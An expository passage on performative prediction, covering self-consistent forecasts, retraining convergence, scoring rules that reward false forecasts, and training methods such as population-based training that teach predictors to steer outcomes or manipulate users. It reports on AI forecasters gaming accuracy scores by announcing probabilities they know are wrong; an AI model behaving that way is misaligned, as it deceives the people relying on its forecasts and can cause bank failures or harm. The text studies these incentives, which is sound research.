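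Such a comparison can be much harder to arrange in medicine. King and Mertens describe a patient in a coma for whom neurological tests predict a poor outcome, meaning death or a severe and lasting disorder of consciousness. The doctors withdraw life support for the patient's sake, and the patient dies. The prediction has come true, but the patient might have recovered with continued treatment. This can happen without anyone being careless or dishonest. The doctors knew that a poor prognosis would lead them to end treatment, and they may have been right to end it.

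Suppose a hospital stops treating 100 patients because a test predicts they will never regain consciousness, and all of them die. The test's record would be perfect even if 30 of them could have recovered, so the deaths are no reason for doctors to become more confident in it. To find out how accurate the test is, the hospital would need to know what happens to similar patients when doctors do not act on the result. It could, for example, run the test and keep the result from doctors for a time, but that could mean prolonging treatment for people who will never regain consciousness, which some of them would not have wanted.

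## When a published forecast can still be correct

A forecaster who expects people to react to a forecast can try to publish a figure that will be correct after they react. Whether such a figure exists depends on the *reaction function* f, which gives the true probability f(p) of an event once the forecaster has announced p. For example, if the event is a bank failure and f(0.1) = 0.3, the bank has a 30% chance of failing after the forecaster announces 10%, so the forecast is too low. Announcing 30% instead may not help, because depositors will react to that figure too, and f(0.3) might be 0.6. A forecast p is *self-consistent* if f(p) = p, so that it is still correct after people react to it. In mathematics, such a p is called a fixed point of f.

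### Why a continuous curve must cross the diagonal

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers plan around the price they expect, while Simon studied election forecasts. All three concluded that a correct public prediction exists if the predicted quantity has a lowest and a highest possible value and the reaction function is continuous. Continuity means that a small enough change in the forecast changes the outcome only slightly.

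A drawing proves this for a single probability, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner credit it to Simon. The drawing is a square, with the forecast p running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the true probability f(p) running from 0 to 1 up the side. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve f starts on the left edge on or above the diagonal, because f(0) cannot be less than 0, and ends on the right edge on or below it, because f(1) cannot be more than 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is self-consistent. For several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both 1954 papers used.

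The proof shows that a correct public forecast can exist, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that finding it requires knowing the whole reaction function, including how much people will believe the forecast, so forecasters may never find it even if it exists. Grunberg and Modigliani's answer, which Harel (2026) quotes in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, is that anyone who can make a correct private prediction must already know how people form expectations and act on them, and can therefore work out the reaction to a public one.

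To predict privately whether depositors will run on a bank, a forecaster has to know how they behave given what they believe now. If she plans to publish the prediction, she also has to know how they would behave after reading it, and past data may contain no similar warning.

### A bank with three correct forecasts

A reaction function can cross the diagonal more than once. Suppose a bank has three large depositors, and each of them independently withdraws with probability p after reading that the bank will fail with probability p. If at least two withdraw, the bank has a 98% chance of failing. Otherwise it has a 2% chance. The probability that at least two of the three withdraw is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which equals 3p² − 2p³, so the reaction function is

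f(p) = 0.02 + 0.96(3p² − 2p³).

This curve is S-shaped. It is steepest in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, where a slightly different forecast hardly changes what the depositors do. It meets the diagonal three times.

| Announced forecast p | Chance that at least two withdraw | True probability f(p) | Slope of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.13% | 0.13% | 2.13% | 0.12 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.44 |
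| 97.87% | 99.87% | 97.87% | 0.12 |

All three forecasts are correct for the same bank, with the same loans and the same cash. About one in fifty such banks fails if the forecaster announces 2.1%, and nearly all of them fail if the forecaster announces 97.9%. Either forecast would give the forecaster a good record, so the forecaster needs a reason other than accuracy to choose among the three.

The slopes in the table show what happens if the forecaster starts with a wrong figure and keeps correcting it. Suppose she announces 45%, observes how often such banks fail, and announces the observed figure next time, repeating this after each forecast. Her forecasts fall from 45% to 43%, 40%, 35%, 30%, 22%, 14%, 7% and 3%, and settle at 2.1%. If she starts at 55%, they rise in the same way and settle at 97.9%. Each revision multiplies a small distance from a self-consistent forecast by roughly the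 slope of f at that point. Near 50%, an error grows by 44% with every revision, while near 2.1% or 97.9% it shrinks to about an eighth. The 50% forecast is as correct as the other two, but a forecaster who learns by trial and error will almost never end up there. For both rising and falling curves, repeated revision settles at a crossing if the slope there is between −1 and 1 and the first forecast is close enough.

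How much people believe the forecast can change the number of crossings. Suppose the depositors discount the forecast by half and withdraw with probability p/2. The curve then meets the diagonal only once, at about 2.0%. If the forecaster wrongly thought that they believed her fully, she might announce 97.9%, and the true probability would be about 48%. Palacio-Vera similarly studies what he calls trackers, people who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run. He finds that the main obstacle to a correct public forecast among them is the forecaster's credibility.

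He contrasts trackers with hermits, who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road. If a forecast of heavy traffic keeps drivers away, f slopes downwards, and a continuous curve that only falls can cross the diagonal only once. In Palacio-Vera's model, people also revise their expectations after each mistake. He finds that if enough of them are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how much people believe her.

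### When no correct forecast exists

A single jump in the reaction function can leave no forecast that is correct once published. Suppose an epidemic has a 90% chance of overwhelming the hospitals if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it closes schools and bans large gatherings. The government takes these measures only if the published forecast is above 50%. Any forecast up to 50% is then too low, because the true probability is 90%, and any higher forecast is too high, because the measures reduce the probability to 10%. On the drawing, the curve drops from 0.9 to 0.1 just past the middle without touching the diagonal. If the forecaster keeps correcting her forecast, she alternates between 90% and 10% forever.

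A correct forecast would again exist if the government tightened its measures steadily as the forecast rose. If a forecast of p led to an outcome of f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, a forecast of 50% would be correct. Repeatedly revising the forecast to match the outcome it would produce would also lead to 50%, with shrinking swings above and below it, because the slope is −0.8. If the government instead phased in all its measures as the forecast rose from 45% to 55%, a forecast of 50% would still be correct, but the slope there would be −8. A forecaster who began at 51% would move to 42%, then to 90%, and then keep alternating between 10% and 90%. A continuous response guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but repeated revision may not find it.

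Only a downward jump can rule out a self-consistent forecast. The curve must get from above the diagonal to below it, and it can avoid touching the diagonal only by jumping down across it. If a higher forecast always makes the event at least as likely, as in a bank run, a self-consistent forecast exists even if depositors panic suddenly at some threshold. This supports Harel's view that only self-defeating reactions, which he divides into three kinds, can make correct prediction impossible.

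A reaction is *weak* if it is predictable and the people reacting are not trying to falsify the forecast, as in the epidemic example. Harel argues that weak reactions often violate the continuity assumption. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share of the vote can take only eleven values, so it cannot vary continuously with a forecast. Continuity can also fail when newspapers round forecasts, or when shoppers who would pay $39.99 refuse to pay $40. An exactly correct forecast may therefore not exist, but some of these violations matter little in practice. A forecast placed at a downward jump across the diagonal can be wrong by no more than the height of the jump. With a million voters, the steps in the vote share are tiny, but in the epidemic example the jump is 80 points high, and a forecast of 50% is wrong by 40 points. The ten-voter example also concerns forecasts of vote share,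 and the probability that a candidate wins can vary continuously even when the number of votes cannot.

A *strong* reaction is one that can't be predicted, even though nobody is trying to falsify the forecast. In Harel's example, a physicist correctly works out that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the forecast and invents a technology that can. Harel concludes that the reaction function is undefined in this case because nobody could have foreseen the invention. He accepts that inventions can make private predictions wrong too, but points out that this one would probably never have happened without the forecast. His argument works best against forecasts that say with certainty what will happen. A forecaster who gives probabilities can allow some chance that somebody will find a way to deflect the asteroid, though she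 may have little basis for the number.

A reaction is *vicious* if people intend it to make the forecast wrong. They can always succeed if they control the outcome and choose it after hearing the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player must show her coin first, and thought it had little practical importance. Harel disagrees, and suggests that firms subject to price controls may deliberately produce less than the official forecast, because the shortage makes the controlled price look too low and may persuade the government to raise it. He offers this as one possible explanation for the shortages that often follow price controls, but admits it would be hard to verify because the firms would hide what they were doing.

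A correct forecast can also be impossible in well-behaved markets where no one is trying to make it fail. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it relies on a very narrow class of data.

Yet Perdomo claims that it is always possible to predict social events accurately, however the predictions influence the data. This is compatible with the epidemic example if "accurately" describes a long series of forecasts rather than each one. Suppose the forecaster faces many such epidemics and announces 50% for half of them, chosen at random, and 51% for the rest. The hospitals are overwhelmed in 90% of the cases where she said 50% and in 10% of the cases where she said 51%. The overall rate is 50%, almost exactly her average forecast. Someone who checked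 her record by grouping forecasts into bands a few points wide would find nothing wrong with it, but either number would be nearly useless to a hospital manager preparing for one particular epidemic.

### Retraining as repeated revision

Developers who retrain a model on recent data revise a forecast in much the same way, usually without a reaction function in mind. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues describe a model by its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that developers will see once they have deployed the model and people have reacted to it. D corresponds to f, but it gives a distribution over a whole population's characteristics and outcomes instead of one probability. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a single case z.

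A model θ\* is *performatively stable* if, on data drawn from D(θ\*), no other model has a lower average loss. Retraining on the data that it produces therefore gives back the same model. This is the counterpart of a self-consistent forecast. A model is *performatively optimal* if it minimises the performative risk

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data drawn from D(θ).

A model is stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data it produces. It is optimal if its loss on those data is no higher than the loss any other model would have on the data that other model would produce.

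The paper uses a biased coin as its example, and the same mathematics works for loans. Suppose a lender divides applicants into a risky group and a safe group. The lender charges more interest when it estimates a higher chance of default, and the higher interest makes default more likely. A risky applicant's chance of default is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the lender's estimate exceeds 50%. A safe applicant's chance is 30% minus a fifth of the amount by which the estimate falls below 50%. The lender's model has one parameter, which sets how far both estimates are from 50%, above it for the risky group and below it for the safe group.

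| Model | Estimate for risky group | True default rate for risky group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model overestimates the risk but has the lower average error. It exaggerates the difference between the groups, which pushes default rates up in the risky group and down in the safe group, and outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. Retraining would not find this model, because each round assumes that default rates will stay as they were in the latest data. If the lender starts with an estimate of 70% for the risky group, 74% of that group defaults. Retraining raises the estimate to 74%, then to 74.8%, and so on towards 75%.

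### When retraining converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can change when the model changes. If two models' parameters differ by a distance d, the distributions they produce differ by at most εd. The paper measures the difference between distributions by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.

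The other two constants describe the loss function. β is its smoothness, a limit on how fast the gradient of the loss (the slope that training follows downhill) can change as the parameters or the data change. γ is its strong convexity, which measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. If γ is large, the best model is clearly better than its neighbours, so a small change in the data cannot move it far. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

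For a model that announces a single probability and is trained with squared error, β and γ are both 2, and ε is the steepest slope of f. The condition then requires the slope of f to stay strictly between −1 and 1. The three-depositor bank doesn't meet it, because its curve reaches a slope of 1.44. Retraining still settles from almost any starting point, but the starting point determines whether it settles at 2.1% or 97.9%. The condition is therefore sufficient for convergence but not always necessary. If any one of the three assumptions is dropped, though, there are problems on which retraining never converges. For example, with a linear loss, which has no curvature, retraining can alternate between two extreme models however weakly people react.

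The paper also shows that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. Stable and optimal models are therefore close together when reactions are weak. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that when reactions are stronger, retraining can converge to the worst model available. In its example, the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ) times the squared distance from the stable model. If ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, that factor is negative, so every other model has a lower risk, but retraining still converges to the stable one. The two results are consistent because the optimal model, though as far from the stable one as the example allows, is still within 2Lε/γ of it.

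### Weaker assumptions and missing data

Later work has relaxed most of these conditions. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) treats cases where only part of the data responds to the model. If at least a share α of the data never responds, retraining converges when ε < γ/((1 − α)β), so people who ignore the model make the process more stable. With α at one half, the rest of the data can be twice as sensitive as when all of it responds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports the first stability guarantees for arbitrary reactions, including sudden jumps. It uses no-regret learning, methods whose average loss over time comes close to that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Related work looks for stable mixtures, in which the developer draws the deployed model at random from several, much as the epidemic forecaster alternated between 50% and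 51%.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys many other extensions. Some cover developers who update a model after each new case instead of retraining it on a whole population. Others allow non-convex losses, which are typical of neural networks, but guarantee only a model that small adjustments would barely improve. In the original theory, people respond to a model's exact parameters, which they can rarely see. In a newer version, they respond to the model's predictions, and the loss must be convex in those predictions, a condition that neural networks can satisfy much more easily.

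The original theory also assumes that people have finished reacting before the developers retrain, and that they react to each model as if it were the first. Drivers may adjust to new route advice within hours, but loan applicants can take years to work out what a lender rewards. Researchers have therefore studied cases where the data depend on both the current model and the previous state of the population. Retraining then converges only if the population would settle down under an unchanged model. If several lenders retrain on the same pool of customers, each one's data also depend on the others' models, and the process can become chaotic.

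Nearly all of this is theory. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has mapped D(θ) by deploying a range of models in the real world and recording the results. Such a study would be slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. Most experiments take a real dataset and add an invented reaction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, for example, took real credit records and simulated applicants changing details, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score. The researchers choose the size of ε in such an experiment, so convergence there is weak evidence that a real lender's retraining would converge.

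A developer may not be able to settle the matter from its own records either. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that data from a single deployed model show how people responded to the predictions it made, but not how those people would have responded to different ones. A forecaster who has always announced a 2% chance of failure for sound banks knows only how often they fail after that forecast. To learn whether a forecast of 98% would also prove correct, she would have to publish some much higher forecasts for sound banks, and some of those banks might fail as a result.

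## What an accuracy score rewards when forecasts have effects

Developers usually judge forecasters by their accuracy. When forecasts do not affect events, developers can choose a measure of accuracy that always gives a forecaster her best expected score for announcing the probabilities she believes. But the same measure can reward her for making events easier to predict, and even for announcing probabilities she knows to be wrong, if her forecasts affect events. The calculations below are for a forecaster who always announces whatever gives her the best expected score. Whether an AI system behaves like this depends on how its developers train it.

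### Why honesty is best when a forecast has no effect

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on the probability she announced and what then happened. The rule is *proper* if no announcement gives her a better expected score than the probability she believes, and *strictly proper* if every other announcement gives her a worse one.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing, and the forecaster loses points equal to the difference between her forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. An honest forecast of 30% loses 0.7 if the bank fails and 0.3 if it survives, which averages 0.42. A forecast of 0% loses 1 if the bank fails and nothing otherwise, which averages 0.30. Under this rule, a forecaster does best by rounding every probability to 0% or 100%.

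The Brier loss avoids this by squaring the difference. If an event has probability q and the forecaster announces p, her expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the square of her error, and it is zero only if p = q. The second is the loss that even a perfect forecaster has because the event is uncertain. It is largest, at 0.25, when q is 50%, and it is zero when q is 0% or 100%. If the forecast has no effect, the forecaster can't change the second term, so she does best by announcing q. For the bank with a 30% chance of failing, an honest forecast loses 0.21 on average, and a forecast of 20% or 40% loses 0.22.

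The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers use it to train language models to predict text.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasts do not affect the predicted event. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, but later authors have often left it unstated.

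### A preference for predictable outcomes

When the forecast does affect the event, the true probability is f(p) instead of a fixed q, and the expected loss becomes

L(p) = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The forecaster can now reduce both terms. She can announce a more accurate figure or one that makes the event less uncertain.

The bank with three large depositors, from the previous section, had three self-consistent forecasts. The first term is zero for each of them, so the expected loss is p(1 − p). This is about 0.021 for both the 2.1% and the 97.9% forecasts, so the Brier loss gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the world in which the bank survives. The 50% forecast is just as well calibrated, but its expected loss is 0.25, about twelve times as high, because half of such banks then fail and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

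Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who predicts traffic on two routes. Jams are hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. She can raise her accuracy score by falsely predicting a terrible jam on Route A, because all the drivers then take Route B, where her forecast is accurate. The false forecast doesn't lower her score, since nobody finds out whether Route A would have jammed if drivers had used it.

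Replacing the Brier loss with another strictly proper score does not remove this preference. Under any such score, an honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex (upward-curving) function of the true probability, so its highest value over any range is at one of the ends. If an event has several self-consistent forecasts, one between the lowest and highest therefore never scores best. The two ends can tie under the Brier loss because it gives honest forecasts of 2.1% and 97.9% the same expected score. A lopsided score would break the tie, but someone would have to decide which end is better for each kind of event, since a high probability is good news for a recovery but not for a bank failure.

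### When a false forecast scores better

So far, the forecaster has had honest forecasts to choose from. But she may do better still with a dishonest one, even if only one honest forecast exists. Suppose a bank's chance of failing is

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p.

If the forecaster announces 0%, the bank fails 20% of the time, and every 10 points she adds to the forecast add 4 points to the true probability. A self-consistent forecast satisfies p = 0.2 + 0.4p, so 0.6p = 0.2 and p is one third. Her expected loss for any announcement p is

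L(p) = f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p²

= p² + f(p)(1 − 2p)

= p² + (0.2 + 0.4p)(1 − 2p)

= p² + 0.2 − 0.4p + 0.4p − 0.8p²

= 0.2 + 0.2p².

This is lowest at p = 0, so the forecaster gets the best score by announcing that the bank cannot fail, even though she knows that one in five such banks will fail after she says so.

| Announced forecast | True probability | Squared error | Loss from uncertainty | Expected Brier loss |
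|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 10% | 24% | 0.020 | 0.182 | 0.202 |
| 20% | 28% | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |

The forecast of 0% is wrong by 20 points, which adds 0.040 to the penalty. But it also makes failure rarer and so easier to predict, which lowers the penalty by 0.062.

Small lies add especially little to the forecaster's penalty because the score squares the error. If she announces one percentage point less than one third, her forecast is wrong by 0.6 points, which adds only 0.00004. The fall in uncertainty lowers her penalty by about 0.0013, which is 37 times as much.

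In this example, the false forecast prevents about 13 failures in every 100 banks. For a weaker bank with f(p) = 0.4 + 0.4p, the honest forecast is two thirds, but the forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing 100%. The bank then fails 80% of the time, which is about 13 more failures in every 100 than under the honest forecast. The false forecast lowers the forecaster's expected Brier loss by the same amount in both cases.

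Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives a general formula for reactions of this kind, in which the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. If f is a straight line with slope s, and s is less than one half, the best report is

(1 − s)/(1 − 2s)

times as far from 50% as the honest one, or 0% or 100% if that would take it out of range. With a slope of 0.4, the factor is 3. One third is 16.7 points below 50%, and three times that distance leads to 0%. With a slope of 0.1, the factor is only 1.125, so the forecaster would report an honest 20% as about 16%.

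Chan also considers events that become less predictable after a confident forecast, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. For these events, a forecaster gains by moving her forecast towards 50% rather than exaggerating it.

Auditors could fine forecasters who misreport. Chan models an expected fine that grows with the square of the misreport, and finds that larger fines bring the best report closer to the honest one. But no fine of this kind, however large, makes complete honesty optimal unless the honest probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. A very small lie adds a negligible fine and negligible error, because both grow with the square of the misreport.

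### How wrong the best report can be

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies the problem for strictly proper scores in general. In the paper, f(p) is the forecaster's belief about the event, given that she has announced p. A report p is honest, and therefore self-consistent, if p = f(p). The report with the best expected score corresponds to a performatively optimal model. The forecaster knows f, but the person who chooses the scoring rule does not.

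They illustrate this with a newspaper's AI that forecasts bank runs. In their example, the probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so the honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The forecasts of 10% and 90% tie, each with an expected Brier loss of 0.09. But if the AI announces 100%, a run follows 94.6% of the time, and the expected loss is only 0.054. The best report below 50% is about 3%, with a loss of 0.078. An AI that minimised its Brier loss would therefore announce a certain run, even though the honest forecasts gave it no reason to prefer a run.

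Oesterheld and colleagues prove that switching to another strictly proper score can't rule this out. For any such score and any honest forecast other than complete certainty, they construct a reaction function under which some dishonest report scores better. This happens even though the slope of f in their construction is less than 1, which means that the true probability changes by less than the forecast does and that only one honest forecast exists.

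These cases are common. For smooth reaction functions drawn at random, Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the best report is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. With the Brier loss and a yes-or-no event, the slope of the expected loss at an honest report p is f′(p)(1 − 2p), where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. If the slope of the expected loss is not zero, the forecaster can reduce her loss by moving her report slightly in one direction. It is zero only if people do not react to small changes in the forecast or if p is exactly 50%. Even then, the honest report may not be the best one, as in the three-depositor bank, where 50% is the worst possible report.

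The same calculation limits how wrong the best report can be. For the Brier loss and a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound becomes

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |p − 0.5|.

The left side is the gap between what the forecaster announces and what she believes. With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, the best report is 0%, which is 50 points from 50%, so the bound is 0.4 × 50 = 20 points, exactly the error. For the lender in the previous section, the slope was 0.2, and the model with the lowest loss estimated the risky group's default rate at 83.3%. The bound is 0.2 × 33.3 = 6.7 points, which is also exactly how much that model overestimated.

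If a forecaster can move the true probability by at most a tenth of any change in her forecast, her best report is at most 5 points from the truth, because no report is more than 50 points from 50%. The best report can also be close to the truth when her overall influence is large, if f is nearly flat around that report. In the three-depositor bank, the best reports are about 0.5% and 99.5%, each 1.5 points from the truth, but the choice between them determines whether most such banks survive.

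A forecaster with more influence can also seem more honest. Suppose the honest forecast is still one third but the slope is 0.9. The highest-scoring report is again 0%, which lowers the true probability to 3.3%. Her forecast is off by only 3.3 points, although it moved the true probability by 30. An auditor who compared her forecasts with outcomes would find a smaller error than when the slope was 0.4, even though her effect on events had more than doubled. In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, the largest possible error rises with the slope up to 0.5 and then falls, because people's reactions increasingly make any forecast come true.

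The size of the error depends on the score. For a yes-or-no event, the error is at most about 22 points times the slope under the logarithmic score, compared with 50 points times the slope under the Brier loss. With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, the report with the best expected logarithmic score is about 18%, and the bank then fails about 27% of the time. This 9-point error is smaller than the 20-point error under the Brier loss, but still large enough to mislead depositors.

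For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows a limit on the slope of the reaction function can choose a strictly proper score that makes the error as small as she likes. But mistakes at some probabilities must then matter vastly more than mistakes at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy at probabilities near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. They prove that every score that achieves a small error has this imbalance, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. An AI system trained on such a score might barely learn to predict some probabilities. For events with three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function with a given limit on its slope.

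To see how large the errors might typically be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for events with five outcomes. They found the best report under the Brier loss in 948 cases (the other runs took too long). The average Euclidean distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.10, about the same as for a yes-or-no forecast that is wrong by 7 percentage points. The errors were usually far below the limit set by the forecaster's influence alone, and they depended somewhat more on how uncertain the honest forecast was than on how much influence the forecaster had. These results suggest that substantial errors do not require unusual reaction functions, but they are not estimates for any real forecaster because the reaction functions were random.

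### Forecasters without beliefs

Oesterheld and colleagues mostly assume that a forecaster has explicit beliefs, which she can report honestly or dishonestly. It is debatable whether a language model has such beliefs, and a simple credit-scoring formula has none. But most of the mathematics applies without them. The formulas for the expected loss and the bounds on the error stay the same if f(p) is defined as how often the event happens after a system outputs p. The gap between p and f(p) then measures inaccuracy instead of dishonesty. The lender's model, for example, was inaccurate but not dishonest when it overestimated the risk of default.

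The explanation for the error depends on what the forecaster knows. A forecaster who knows f can work out which false report will score best. A system with no representation of its own influence can arrive at the same report only if something else selects it, for example when developers try several versions and keep the one with the lowest loss. An inaccurate output from such a system is not evidence that it contains a better estimate it isn't reporting.

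### Does one forecaster have enough influence?

Most forecasters hardly affect the events they predict, and the bounds suggest that these problems matter little in practice for them. If a change of 10 points in a forecaster's report moves the true probability by only a tenth of a point, the slope is 0.01, and her best report is within half a point of the truth. She also has only one honest forecast, because the slope is far below 1.

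An error of half a percentage point can still matter for rare events. With a slope of 0.01 and an honest forecast of 2%, Chan's formula gives a best report of about 1.5%, which understates the risk by a quarter. If the honest forecast is below about 0.5%, the best report is 0%, so a forecaster who minimised her Brier loss would describe some rare disasters as impossible. The logarithmic score prevents this, because its penalty is infinite if an event happens after a forecast of 0%.

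The objection is much weaker if many people rely on the same system. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a simple prediction market in which the event depends on a weighted average of the traders' forecasts. The limit on a trader's error is proportional to her weight. Suppose depositors act on the average of 100 equally influential forecasts, and the slope of their reaction to this average is 0.4. Each forecaster then has an effective slope of 0.004, and under the Brier loss her best report is within 0.2 points of the truth. If the same depositors react just as strongly but all consult one AI system, that system has all the influence the 100 forecasters shared, so its slope is 0.4 and the limit is 20 points.

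A chatbot with millions of users is harder to classify. Each answer goes to one person and may have almost no effect on whether a bank fails, but a change to the model can move millions of answers in the same direction. If developers choose between two versions by their overall accuracy after release, the relevant slope is the one for all users together. The relevant slope may be close to zero if training gives each answer credit only for its own effect, even though the combined effect on the bank is just as large.

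A forecaster with a small audience can also have great influence if her forecast goes to the person who controls the outcome, such as a doctor deciding whether to continue a coma patient's life support.

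## Which training methods teach a predictor to steer

Even when a score rewards steering, a predictor may not learn to steer, because training methods use scores differently. Some methods move a forecast towards the outcomes that followed it, ignoring whether the forecast helped cause them. Others keep whichever predictor scored best, even if it did so by steering.

In the previous section's example, a bank fails with probability f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p after a forecast of p. The only self-consistent forecast is one third, but a forecast of 0% has the lowest expected Brier loss. Training with this loss can lead to either forecast, depending on the method.

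### Two ways to learn from the same banks

Suppose a model announces 50% for many such banks, and its developers train it by gradient descent, which changes a model in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. For one bank the loss is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the bank failed and 0 if it survived. The training program reads y from a file of outcomes. To decide which way to step, it calculates how the loss would change if p were slightly different while y stayed the same, which gives a slope of 2(p − y). Averaged over many banks, this is

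2(p − f(p)) = 2(p − 0.2 − 0.4p) = 1.2p − 0.4.

The slope is positive at 50%, so training lowers the forecast, and negative at 0%, so training raises it. The forecast settles at one third, the only point where the slope is zero.

The true slope of the expected loss has a second term, because a different forecast would also have changed how many banks failed:

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p) = (1.2p − 0.4) + (0.4 − 0.8p) = 0.4p.

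This is zero only at 0%, the best-scoring forecast. Ordinary supervised training omits the second term because the outcome data don't record what would have happened after a different forecast. It therefore stops at the self-consistent forecast, as the lender's retraining does.

Now suppose the developers release two versions, one announcing 33.3% and the other 23.3%, each to its own large set of banks, and keep the one with the lower average loss. The first has an expected loss of 0.222 and the second 0.211, so they keep the second. They then try 13.3%, which has an expected loss of 0.204, and keep lowering the forecast until it reaches 0%. They don't have to work out f, because they score each version on banks that reacted to it, so the comparison includes the effect of the forecasts.

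Random variation can hide a difference this small. The developers would need about 2,600 banks for each version for the expected gap between 33.3% and 23.3% to be twice its standard error. A company with millions of users can collect that many outcomes quickly, but there are too few national elections for a forecaster ever to do so.

Reinforcement learning makes outputs more likely if they earn more reward. If the reward for each forecast depends on what happened after that forecast was published, this method too will tend to push the predictor towards 0%, because the predictor learns from the consequences of trying different forecasts.

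Demski's *Partial Agency* makes a similar argument about answers that affect later questions. Suppose a neural network could give a slightly worse answer today that would make tomorrow's question much easier. Supervised training would weaken the parts of the network that produced today's worse answer. It would strengthen the parts that produced a good answer tomorrow, but these need not be the parts that made the question easy. The manipulation therefore tends to disappear unless the same parts do both. Reinforcement learning does not have this limitation, because it can credit an action with later rewards. Demski calls these "very rough intuitions", but some experiments support them.

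### How an outer loop exposed the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built simple environments, which they call unit tests, to find out which training methods teach a model to make later outcomes easier to predict. In one, a model predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the most accurate prediction is zero for each. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but lowers the total error over the two steps if the first number's usual variance is more than that.

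Models trained only by gradient descent passed the test, meaning they did not learn this trick. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly changes settings such as the size of the training steps. Large populations trained this way often failed the test. The loss function had not changed, but a copy that kept sacrificing accuracy on the second number had an easy first number when the copies were compared, which made it more likely to survive.

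In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always raises the current reward by half a point but lowers the next one by a full point. The researchers used reinforcement learning that counted only the current reward, so the agent should have learned to defect. It did so under ordinary training, but under population-based training, agents often cooperated with their future selves. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made cooperation more common.

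Training can produce this behavior even without an outer loop. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, failed the same test in three of five runs, although it too counted only immediate rewards. In those runs, the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated just after having cooperated, when rewards were higher. The algorithm therefore credited the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one. Developers who want a short-sighted system can't rely on a short-sighted objective alone, because the learning algorithm may credit an action with rewards it didn't cause.

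Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, a remedy that moves the models between copies of the environment as they train. If a model makes its environment easier to predict, the next model placed there gets the benefit. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. However, with ten agents and a comparison after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

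It did not work well in a more realistic experiment with a simulated news service. At each step a user arrives, and the recommender predicts which type of article the user will click and puts it at the top. Seeing an article increases that type of user's interest in its topic, and users who like what they see return more often. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by predicting better, by changing users' preferences, or by driving away users who are hard to predict.

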